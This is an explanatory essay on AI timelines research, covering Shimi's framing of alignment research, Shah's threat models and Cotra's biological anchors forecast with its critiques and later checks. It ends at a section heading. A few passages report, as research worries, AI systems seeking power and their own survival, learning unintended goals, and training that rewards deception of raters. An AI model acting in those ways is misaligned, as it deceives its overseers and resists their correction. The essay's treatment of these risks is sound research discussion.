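# AI timelines research and its role in defining what alignment research studies

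## What timelines research is and why it was proposed as a paradigm

AI timelines research is the attempt to estimate when people will build AI systems with a specified level of capability. AI researchers, economists and amateur forecasters use methods ranging from opinion surveys to models of computer hardware prices. Governments, companies and research funders use the results to plan.

Alignment researchers work on making AI systems do what people want. The systems that worry them most do not exist yet, so they have to make assumptions about what those systems will be like. In 2021 Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher with a strong interest in the philosophy of science, proposed that timelines research helps supply those assumptions. In his view, it does for alignment roughly what founding work does for a natural science.

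### What the date is a date of

Timelines researchers usually ask when someone will build transformative AI, and the answer depends heavily on the milestone they choose. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters have since often used something easier to measure, such as a tenfold speed-up in economic growth. The term describes the AI's effects and leaves open how it works inside. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is instead defined by ability, as AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Other forecasters ask when AI research will be automated, meaning that AI systems do all or nearly all of the work of building better AI systems. A company could reach that point while farms, hospitals and courts ran much as before.

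Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, list eight definitions of AGI in current use. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance on most economically valuable work. Ryan Greenblatt set a much higher bar, matching or beating the best human experts on virtually all cognitive tasks. The review also defines one milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), inconsistently. In one place it means that machines outperform people at every task, and in another that they carry out most professions as well as a typical person. A forecaster could reasonably expect these to happen years apart.

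The effect on the dates is large. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. For "full automation of labor" the median was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of this gap to deployment, because they read full automation as requiring businesses to use the machines and HLMI as requiring only that somebody build them. But they also treat the gap as an effect of framing, and report that different framings of the same definition can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years.

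They recommend separating three events that a forecast might be about: a system with the capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; firms build the capability into products and workflows; and productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states measurably change. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector lagged the first adoption by two to four decades. The lag for AI could be shorter, because software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch) and a capable enough AI system might help with its own deployment. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. For safety, the relevant event is usually the first, since a dangerous system can do harm before anyone sells it.

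Takeoff speed, or how quickly AI moves from roughly human-level to far beyond it, is a separate question from when human-level AI will arrive. One person may expect human-level AI in 2045 and vastly superhuman AI a month later, while another may expect human-level AI in 2029 followed by ten years of gradual improvement. The two questions are linked because AI systems that speed up AI research shorten the time between all later milestones. Tom Davidson modeled this feedback loop in 2023 and found that disagreement about takeoff results largely from disagreement about how quickly AI can take over the work of human researchers.

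### The quantities behind the forecasts

Many forecasts start from deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's leading AI systems. A deep learning system is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures its error, and changes each number slightly to reduce the error. Programmers don't write the resulting skills by hand, so a forecaster can ask how much training a skill will take without knowing how the network will perform it.

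Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run such a system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have since announced data center investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Many developers now also increase inference-time compute, the calculation a trained model does while working on an answer.

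Raw compute understates progress because it leaves out improvements in algorithms. Effective compute includes them by multiplying raw compute by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date. Suppose a laboratory in 2024 can train a network to a given level of performance with a quarter of the compute that 2020 methods needed. With 2020 as the reference date, a 2024 training run of 10²⁵ FLOP then counts as 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute.

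Scaling laws relate these inputs to performance. Researchers found them by training many networks of different sizes and plotting the results. The simplest law for compute is L = (C₀/C)^α, where L is the network's prediction error, C is compute, and C₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. The improvement is slow but regular, which makes it useful for forecasting. But the law describes only prediction error, and doesn't specify how low the error must be for a network to run a company or do original research. Anyone who forecasts such a milestone from compute therefore has to add an assumption about how the two are related.

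### Kuhn on paradigms

That added assumption comes with a picture of the future system as a very large neural network that acquires its abilities in training. A field that shared such a picture, and the questions that follow from it, would have something like a paradigm.

The term "paradigm" comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. In the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn applies it to achievements impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them problems to solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* entry explains that he also used the word more broadly, for everything a scientific community commits itself to, including theories, instruments, values and metaphysics. Shimi's use is close to this broader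 sense, and covers the theories, interesting questions and standards of success that a field shares. Kuhn calls solving the puzzles that arise within a paradigm "normal science".

Kuhn's best example is electricity. In the first half of the eighteenth century there were almost as many theories of it as there were important experimenters. Some took attraction and friction as basic and explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Others treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic. Still others thought electricity was a fluid that runs through conductors, which explained conduction, but they had trouble explaining many cases of attraction and repulsion. The fluid idea led several of them to try bottling electricity, and in the 1740s this produced the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. The next generation accepted Benjamin Franklin's theory because it explained the jar, although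 it never quite accounted for why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

Electricians could then stop arguing about fundamentals and do narrower work. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb's measurement of the force between charges is normal science in this sense. Earlier attempts with pan balances had produced inconsistent, unusable numbers. Coulomb could design a better apparatus because he already assumed that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance, and the law he found surprised no one.

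A paradigm can also cut a research community off from problems that matter to society, if its concepts and tools give it no way to state them. In *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, another chapter of the book, Kuhn says that a puzzle must have an assured solution, and he doubts that the most pressing problems, such as curing cancer or securing a lasting peace, qualify. He also set medicine, technology and law apart from the sciences because they exist mainly to meet an outside need. Alignment research looks more like those fields than like the study of electricity, so this drawback is relevant to it.

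### Shimi's framing

Shimi set out his proposal in "Epistemological Framing for AI Alignment Research", which he posted on the Alignment Forum, a website that hosts much of the field's discussion. He complained that readers could usually place a new post there only by its author, for example as Paul Christiano's sort of research or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's. In complexity theory, by contrast, which studies how much time and memory computations need, readers recognize a result as one of a few standard types and know from their training what that type is good for. Several people had told Shimi in conversation that alignment should have its own paradigm, and he partly agreed.

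His alternative begins by reducing the problem to three words, "Make AIs well-behaved". "AIs" stands for whatever AI systems people end up building, and "well-behaved" for whatever people actually want those systems to do. Both terms are deliberately vague. Researchers can define them, explore what a definition implies, or try to solve the problem that the definitions pose. Exploring is a separate task because nobody sees all the consequences of a definition when they write it down. Researchers can define and explore each term separately, but solving the problem requires dealing with both at once.

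In this scheme, timelines research is work on defining "AIs", and Shimi's one example is Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting posts. Shimi hardly argues for this placement, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Someone who estimates the compute needed to train a network as capable as a person has already assumed that the first such system will be a trained network, and has said something about its size and training. Alignment researchers who accept the forecast therefore get an object of study as well as a date. Other people can then do normal science on that object, for instance by investigating how neural networks learn and generalize. Some forecasts, such as the survey median of 2047, give only a date. Alignment researchers can infer little more from a date alone than that the nearer it is, the more the system will probably resemble present ones.

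Shimi compared the "AIs" half of the scheme to natural science because it studies a physical phenomenon, the building of AI systems and their behavior. How far this comparison holds is disputed, since the systems do not exist yet. He compared the "well-behaved" half to theoretical computer science, where researchers look for formal stand-ins for informal ideas. For example, the Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, can compute anything that is physically computable, so those who accept the thesis can study computation by studying the machine. Defining "what people want" similarly requires a formal stand-in, which no experiment can provide.

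In one of Shimi's examples, "AIs" means deep learning models that answer questions, and "well-behaved" means that their answers match those of HCH, an idealized process that Christiano devised. In HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", a person answers a question with the help of assistants, each of whom is a copy of that person with assistants of their own, and so on. The solution under test is iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), also Christiano's. It starts with a model that imitates how a person answers easy questions. In the amplification step, a person splits a harder question into parts, gives them to several copies of the model and combines their replies. Developers then carry out the distillation step by training a new model to produce those combined answers directly. They repeat the cycle, and each new model stands in for a deeper tree of consultation.

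Critics might object to IDA in three different ways and mistake them for one argument. One objection is that small errors in distillation could accumulate from round to round, in which case the final model would depart from HCH and IDA would fail on its own terms. Another is that a tree of consulting people could reason its way to a terrible answer. This is an objection to HCH as a definition of "well-behaved", and it would stand even if IDA worked perfectly. A third critic might expect the first dangerous systems to learn by trial and error in the world rather than by answering questions, and so disagree about what "AIs" means.

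Negative results fit as well. In Shimi's example, "AIs" are deep reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error to collect a reward, and "well-behaved" means acting in line with the goals that human behavior reveals. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that an observer cannot determine those goals from behavior, even by preferring simple explanations, because one goal pursued badly can produce the same actions as another pursued well.

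Shimi acknowledged that the boundaries between the categories are not clean. A single paper may both define a standard and show how to meet it, and John Wentworth's research on abstraction fits none of the categories. The two halves also depend on each other. For example, the question of whether a network has learned a goal other than the one its developers trained for only arises if "AIs" means systems produced by training. Shimi wanted people who propose solutions to say which "AIs" and which "well-behaved" they have in mind.

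### Why not one paradigm

Shimi considered and rejected two ways of giving the whole field a single paradigm. One was to organize it around an abstraction such as agency, roughly what it is to have goals and act on them, in the hope that a full understanding would make alignment easy. He granted that this might work but objected that it could take too long. A field's first paradigm is usually poor at answering the questions that later ones treat as fundamental, and the succession of paradigms takes decades at best and sometimes centuries. Because timelines might be short, he thought it reckless to bet everything on that process. Forecasts are therefore both a part of his own scheme and a reason for preferring it. Someone sure that transformative AI was two centuries off would have much less reason to share his objection.

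The other way is to fix one meaning of "AIs" and one of "well-behaved" and require all work to use them. Shimi thought that nobody yet knew enough to choose, least of all for "well-behaved", and that choosing would devalue research into what the terms should mean. Kuhn's warning applies here, because a field that settled too early on a tractable version of the problem could make steady progress on puzzles while the systems people were actually building developed in a different direction. Shimi preferred to have several paradigms side by side in each half of the scheme, with researchers comparing them and attempting solutions in the meantime.

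Rohin Shah had asked for something similar in his talk *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, though Shimi learned of it only when Shah emailed him. The talk reflected Shah's own views, not those of his employer, DeepMind. According to its abstract in *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup*, a threat model is a story of how the world gets from today to a catastrophe caused by AI, and researchers can judge a piece of work by how much less likely it makes that story. Shah wanted every threat model to include a development model, which describes how people arrive at AGI, and a risk model, which describes how AGI then leads to disaster. He also wanted both to use the same notion of AGI.

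Shah's examples show what is missing when a risk model or a predicted route to AGI is used alone. One example is the old worry that an AI maximizing some fixed measure of value would seek power, resources and its own survival. This risk model suggests remedies, such as building systems that optimize only mildly or that learn their goals from people, but it gives no way to judge how likely such a machine is. Another example is the prediction that AGI will come from large language models or from deep reinforcement learning. Shah found both routes plausible, but predicting a route doesn't suggest any remedies without an account of what goes wrong.

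Shah's own threat model has both parts. In it, neural networks trained on diverse tasks develop general skills. Then the world changes, for instance because of a pandemic, and the system adapts competently but no longer does what people want. Shah thought AGI was more likely than not to arise in this way, and he could list things to try, such as interpretability research to check which concepts a network has learned and a cautious fallback policy for unfamiliar situations. Even so, he concluded that the field did not yet have compelling examples of either kind of model.

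Shah's development model and Shimi's "AIs" serve nearly the same purpose, and a timelines forecast can inform either one if it includes an account of how the system comes about. For the other half of the problem, Shah asks what goes wrong, while Shimi asks what people want. Shah's question is probably easier to start on, since a researcher can work to prevent one particular failure without a general theory of good behavior, but an answer to Shimi's would cover more.

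### Kokotajlo's objection

Kokotajlo, whose posts were Shimi's example of timelines research, replied in the comments. He saw research as forming clumps, some better organized than others and large ones containing smaller ones, rather than as fields that either have a paradigm or lack one. On this view, Shimi's post was itself an attempt to make alignment paradigmatic, because it called for paradigms in the parts and a structure to hold them together. Kokotajlo did not mean this as a refutation, and he liked the structure and considered it a safe first step. But he suggested that the post's real message was a warning against settling on a paradigm too early, and he asked what anyone should do differently. People were already writing ambitious overviews of the problem, such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and he saw little sign that they were treating any one of them as final.

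Shimi conceded the main point. An earlier draft had argued openly that alignment should become paradigmatic, and he had rewritten it to hint that his scheme was the right way to do that. But he disagreed that prematurity explained everything. He thought the field's youth explains why it should keep considering several candidates for now, while the division into "AIs", "well-behaved" and solutions exists because alignment is meant to solve a problem. He expected that division to outlast the confusion. He proposed separating each big overview's view of what AI will be from its view of what good behavior is, so that readers can see where the authors really disagree.

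Another commenter doubted that anybody held the position Shimi was attacking, and Shimi could only answer that he had heard it in private conversation. This weakens the post as an attack on that position but does little to undermine his categories, which he planned to test by reviewing a series of Alignment Forum posts with two colleagues, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret. They would include some posts that fit the categories badly. One post that came up for review was a forecast by Kokotajlo.

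## Estimating the date from the brain: the biological anchors report

Kokotajlo's post built on a longer forecast from the year before, Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked when somebody would first be able to afford to train a transformative AI (TAI) model. She circulated the report as a draft in four parts. Holden Karnofsky, who summarized it for lay readers in *Forecasting transformative AI* on Cold Takes, called it the forecast he found most informative.

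In the 2021 AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster. The world economy grows by about 3 percent a year, so she meant growth of about 30 percent, which would double the economy in under three years. Her forecast combines an estimate of how much compute such AI would have needed in 2020 with projections of how much compute a developer could afford in each later year.

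### From the brain to a neural network

The human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Counting about one FLOP per synapse per second gives up to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which Cotra took as her central estimate for the brain. She then assumed that running a transformative model built with 2020 designs would need ten times as much computation as the brain, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, partly because Paul Christiano had found that human technologies tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts.

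She then estimated the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Existing networks performed 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input, and she expected a model working at human speed to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which implies a network of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, had 175 billion, less than a thousandth as many.

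The compute needed for training is then

training FLOP = F × H × N

where F is the FLOP the model uses per second of running, H is the "effective horizon length" in seconds, and N is the number of training examples. Cotra estimated from experiments on existing networks that N grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. The horizon length is how long the model has to run before its trainers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. For a network that predicts the next word of a text, the horizon is about a second. If the task were to manage a research program, it might be years.

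Cotra illustrated the formula with a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. People typically need several hours of play to learn such a game well, but she assumed a horizon of one hour (H = 3,600 seconds). She guessed the model would have to be larger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, and she set F at 10¹¹ and the parameter count at 3 × 10⁹. Her data formula then gives about 65 billion hour-long examples, for a total of roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would have cost $200 million at 2020 prices, which she thought explained why nobody had built such a model.

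Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon length, which she thought could plausibly be anything from one second to several years. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and existing training methods fell far short of that. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading, but it was still much less useful than a person in almost any job. Evolution had produced efficient learners by selecting among animals over whole lifetimes, so engineers might have to judge models over similar periods.

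On the other hand, a person can often judge an action long before its consequences arrive, as when a parent praises a child for doing homework. Developers might also train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain the steps together, as in iterated distillation and amplification, Shimi's example. Cotra was very uncertain which of these considerations would prove stronger.

### The six anchors

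To account for the uncertainty, she split the brain-sized network hypothesis into three, with short, medium and long horizons, and added three others that start from different biological quantities. Each hypothesis is a wide probability distribution over the compute that a transformative model would have required in 2020. She weighted each one by how likely she judged it to be roughly right.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight |
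|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32, with a large upward adjustment | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-level running cost, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes; feedback after years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
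| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime anchor, the simplest, starts from the computation a brain performs in 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that is 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten times what DeepMind had used for AlphaStar, its 2019 StarCraft system. Cotra did not believe this would be enough. AI systems needed far more experience than people: GPT-3's training was equivalent to about 100 human lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar's to about 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language, which a network would have to learn. She therefore raised the median a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily", to 10²⁷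 FLOP.

A further adjustment took it to 10²⁸. Cotra reasoned that if a training run on AlphaStar's scale could produce transformative AI, some rich company would already have done it, or would at least be making a lot of money from trying. She ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and discounted values between there and 10²⁷. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability, about 10 percent of the short-horizon anchor's, and very little of the others'.

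For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first nervous systems by the 10²⁵ FLOP per second performed by all the animals alive at a time. The second number assumes that the average ancestor was like a nematode worm, with 10²¹ alive at once, each performing 10⁴ FLOP per second. The estimate is rough, and Cotra spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other. She used it mainly as an upper limit on the computation needed. By this estimate, AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do much more than the earliest animals with neurons, so researchers evidently didn't need as much computation as evolution used.

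The genome hypothesis rests on the fact that evolution searched over compact genomes of about 750 million bytes rather than over all possible brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything similar. By her method, the hypothesis also implies that learning new video games would cost only about $2 million, though nobody had managed it.

Some readers objected to averaging the anchors at all. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and his main criticism, as summarized in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, was of its "ecumenical" approach. The anchors' medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, and their weights are purely a matter of judgment. In practice, though, the extremes largely cancel. Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that dropping every anchor except the brain-sized network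 with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast.

### From compute to a date

To turn a requirement into a date, Cotra compared it with the compute that the most ambitious developer could buy. Let S(t) be the money spent on the largest training run in year t, E(t) the FLOP that a dollar buys, and R(t) the FLOP that a transformative model requires. The model becomes affordable in the first year when

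S(t) × E(t) ≥ R(t)

All three change over time, and Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra's reasons for her projections. Cotra expected a $1 billion training run by 2025. The largest technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and could borrow several times that, so she thought one of them would be willing to spend $100 billion on the compute for a final training run by 2040. This implies that spending doubles about every two years. In the longer term, she capped spending at 1 percent of the largest country's GDP, citing the Manhattan and Apollo projects as precedents, and assumed it would grow at 3 percent a year.

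She projected that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. She thought her hardware figures were the most likely in the report to be knowably mistaken, because she hadn't interviewed any hardware experts or read the semiconductor industry's own forecasts. She projected that better algorithms would halve R(t) every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, and she spent less time on this projection than on any other main component of the model. She assumed that researchers would have less room to reduce the requirement further if an anchor already implied a low one.

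The lifetime anchor illustrates how the report combines compute requirements, hardware prices and spending. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the required 10²⁸ FLOP would have cost $100 billion. By 2025, on Cotra's trends, the largest training run costs $1 billion and a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, for a total of 4 × 10²⁶. If the requirement halves every 3.5 years, it has fallen to 3.7 × 10²⁷ by then, which is still about nine times what the largest run provides. By 2028 the largest run costs $2.8 billion and a dollar buys 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, for a total of 2.6 × 10²⁷. This exceeds the requirement, which has fallen to 2.1 × 10²⁷, so the model is affordable. These figures are rounded medians, so the exact year shouldn't be taken seriously.

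For each year, Cotra took the share of each anchor's probability that fell within affordable compute, multiplied it by the anchor's weight and added up the results. Her best guess was about 8 percent by 2030, 46 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100, and she gave 2050 as her overall median. She assumed transformative AI had no chance of arriving this century if even the evolution anchor is too low. Strictly, these are probabilities that somebody can afford the compute. They equal the probabilities that transformative AI exists only if a developer also has the data, the training environments and the will to build it.

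The result is sensitive to the inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reproduces the report's probabilities for 2036, which are 2 percent on conservative assumptions, 18 percent on Cotra's best guess and 45 percent on aggressive assumptions. Hadshar kept Cotra's anchors but replaced her other inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament of 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. In the median superforecasts, spending doubled only every 8.4 years and prices halved every 4.1 years. The new inputs moved the median date from 2050 to about 2090, and slower growth in spending accounted for more of the change than any other input.

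### What kind of system the report describes

Cotra's estimates of R(2020) all depend on what researchers could have built with 2020 methods, given two to five years to work out a design. For half the anchors, which together hold 65 percent of the probability, this means a very large neural network of a familiar type. But what an alignment researcher could take from the forecast to study varies a good deal by anchor.

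With a short horizon, the likely system is a language model that developers train to predict text and then refine with ratings from people. Cotra described automating customer service this way, and the chatbots that companies released a few years later are the same kind of system. With a long horizon, her most vivid example is a population of agents that compete and cooperate in simulated worlds, in episodes that last several years of the agents' time. She hoped to recreate something like the pressure that made people intelligent, and in her account our ancestors gained from deceiving enemies as well as from persuading allies. This training might well reward deception too. A researcher who expects the language model would worry more about whether the people rating its answers can tell good ones from bad.

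The lifetime and evolution anchors estimate only the total compute needed for training, without specifying the model's size, so on their own they provide little more than a date.

The choice among these systems can by itself move the date by two decades or more. The median requirement rises ten-millionfold from the short horizon to the long one, which is about 23 doublings. With Cotra's trends for spending, prices and algorithms combined, the gap between affordable compute and the requirement narrows by a little over one doubling a year until spending growth slows. The date depends less on the assumption that networks must resemble those of 2020 in detail, because R(t) falls as algorithms improve. But Cotra modeled a steady fall, and critics concentrated on the possibility that someone would discover a way to build AI with far less compute, which would make R(t) drop suddenly.

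### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the whole approach was a mistake. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) argues this in an imaginary dialogue that opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988, Moravec used the retina to estimate that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. He projected that supercomputers would match it by about 2010 and concluded that strong AI would arrive at about the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, close to his projection, but strong AI did not arrive around then.

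Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters need all three to predict the date. They can extrapolate the first from a graph, but they know little about the second and almost nothing about the third. In the notation above, S(t) and E(t) may be predictable while R(t) is not. He gave the example of a law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, nobody could use it to date the end of the world without knowing the current minimum.

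Yudkowsky also argued that the brain's own compute sets no lower limit on R(t). Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, so the brain must do an enormous amount in parallel, whereas a chip can perform a billion sequential steps in that time. A serial machine can always imitate a parallel one of the same total speed, but not the other way around. Neurons are also noisy, and precise hardware can imitate noisy hardware more efficiently than the reverse. He estimated that the brain is about half a million times less energy-efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows, and he expected its much younger "software" for general intelligence to be wasteful too. He concluded that someone who understood intelligence well could build a human-level mind with less computation than a brain uses.

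Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky had misread the report's purpose, and that the report did not depend on transformative AI coming from modern machine learning. In Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the weaknesses people had pointed out but still found the method useful for setting limits. If a large enough network would work and will be affordable by 2050, transformative AI is possible by 2050. Anyone who finds a cheaper method will get there sooner, so Yudkowsky's points about the brain's wastefulness are reasons to expect an earlier date, not to ignore the bound.

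Yudkowsky had anticipated this. In his dialogue, a character speaking for Open Philanthropy calls the estimate a soft upper bound, and Yudkowsky's own character admits that the point has some merit. He then retreats to the narrower claim that we can learn very little from the biological estimate about when AGI will arrive.

Karnofsky's argument is logically stronger. Moravec's failure is a warning against treating brain-level computing power as sufficient, but Cotra didn't do that. Her median requirement is roughly ten orders of magnitude above the computation in a human lifetime. She needed to claim only that some affordable amount of compute would be enough with known methods, and she put 80 percent probability on the long-horizon requirement or a smaller one. Most readers wanted more than a bound, though. "Probably by the 2050s, possibly much sooner" was a strong claim in 2020, when many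 people thought transformative AI was centuries away, but it's little help to someone choosing between a three-year research project and a fifteen-year one.

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist, whom Alexander discusses in his retrospective, had a different complaint. He thought the report was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power per dollar, would continue. With enough decades of exponential growth, even an absurd requirement such as re-running evolution becomes achievable. He added in passing that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress rested on very little research, a point that turned out to matter more than his main argument.

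### Cotra's revisions

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median ten years earlier, to 2040. She gave transformative AI about a 15 percent chance by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. Hadshar reports that part of the change came from correcting her assumptions about hardware. She had priced compute using an older chip, when a new one offered two to three times as much compute per dollar. She had also used rental prices, when large companies paid a half or a third as much. And developers were getting about half of a chip's theoretical speed in practice, up from a third. Together, these corrections mean that a dollar bought roughly 6 to 14 times as much compute as she had assumed. A fall in technology shares pushed her estimate later, because it made her less confident of a billion-dollar training run by 2025.

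Readers of the update also pointed out a problem with the exponent of 0.8 for training data. Cotra had taken it largely from a 2020 study, but DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla indicated that data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters. On its own, this increases the computation needed to train very large networks. It also means that a smaller network with more data can match a larger one, which weakens the case for assuming a brain-sized network. One reader estimated that there were about 3.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public text. The report's median model needed 22 trillion examples, and the formula doesn't account for running out of data.

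By 2026 Cotra was working at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, and was making forecasts about the coming months. In January 2026 she gave a 10 percent chance of near-full automation of AI research by the end of the year. Weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she judged her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. She has also developed a separate argument about how AI might accelerate AI research, an effect the 2020 model left out.

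### How the parameters have held up

The inputs are easier to check than the final date, and several years of data are now available. In 2025 John Crox compared measurements by Epoch AI with the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model extended hers. Drawing on this comparison, Alexander found that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of compute, so they more or less predicted the data center boom. They had not accounted for developers training models for longer, which made compute grow somewhat faster than they expected, by a factor of 3.6 a year.

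The forecast was furthest off on algorithmic progress. Cotra expected it to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Epoch's figure was 3.0. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, whereas the forecast was 3.6-fold. Over five years, these rates compound to growth of about 140,000-fold and 600-fold. Algorithms account for a factor of about 65 in this more than 200-fold difference, and everything else for a factor of less than 4.

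Cotra underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. She relied mainly on one paper, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra then assumed a slower trend for transformative AI, because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative task that nobody has yet achieved. Her argument was reasonable, but even the unadjusted trend, a factor of only 1.7 a year, was too slow. Alexander attributes this to AlexNet being an easy task to match, with most of the gains already made, while frontier AI had more room for improvement.

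When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the median was 2030. Alexander finds this encouraging for forecasting, since correcting one or two inputs would have produced a prescient forecast. That may be too generous, because the corrected result agrees with what many forecasters now believe, but nobody has yet built transformative AI to show whether the anchors were right. Sarma and colleagues note that compute-based models now generally center on the 2030s and call for independent teams to stress-test them.

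The original model also understated its uncertainty. It gave less than a 10 percent probability to dates as early as those that have since become central estimates. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had identified the reason in a critique that Alexander quotes. Cotra used wide distributions for the compute requirement but single numbers for the rates of progress in hardware and algorithms. Readers could see that the lifetime and evolution anchors were far apart, but they were shown no uncertainty for the parameter that caused the forecast's error.

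The rate of algorithmic progress is still hard to measure. The December 2025 LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's score falls. One commenter thought the figure was too high, partly because developers tune later models to the benchmarks and because test questions leak into training data, but agreed that 3× per year was too low. Forecasters who rerun Cotra's calculation need to know how quickly the compute needed for new abilities falls, which may be quite different from the rate for abilities that earlier models already had.

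Yudkowsky's prediction of a new paradigm has not yet come true. Alexander concludes that progress has mostly followed the scaling trends, apart from a change around 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering. He still credits Yudkowsky for arguing that the report's estimate was too late. Yudkowsky had expected AI before 2050, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because researchers would find something better, and the first possibility now looks likely.

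The anchors themselves are harder to judge. Alexander considers the short-horizon hypothesis ruled out because AI systems already complete tasks that take people hours and have not transformed the economy. But he confuses METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task a finished system can complete, with Cotra's horizon, which is how long trainers must wait for feedback. A model could learn from short exercises and still manage long projects, which is one reason Cotra gave for taking the short-horizon hypothesis seriously.

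Her compute figures allow a more direct check. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP, and six years of 10.7-fold annual growth would bring the largest training runs of 2026 to the equivalent of about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That exceeds the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸, but economic growth has not accelerated tenfold. This counts against the hypothesis without refuting it, because its distribution has a long upper tail. At the same pace, developers would reach the short-horizon median around 2028, the medium-horizon median around 2031 and the long-horizon median in the mid-2030s, though spending can't keep multiplying at this rate for long. Kokotajlo argued in 2021 that even the medium-horizon figure was best read as an upper bound.

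## Asking what could be built with far more compute: Kokotajlo's posts of 2021

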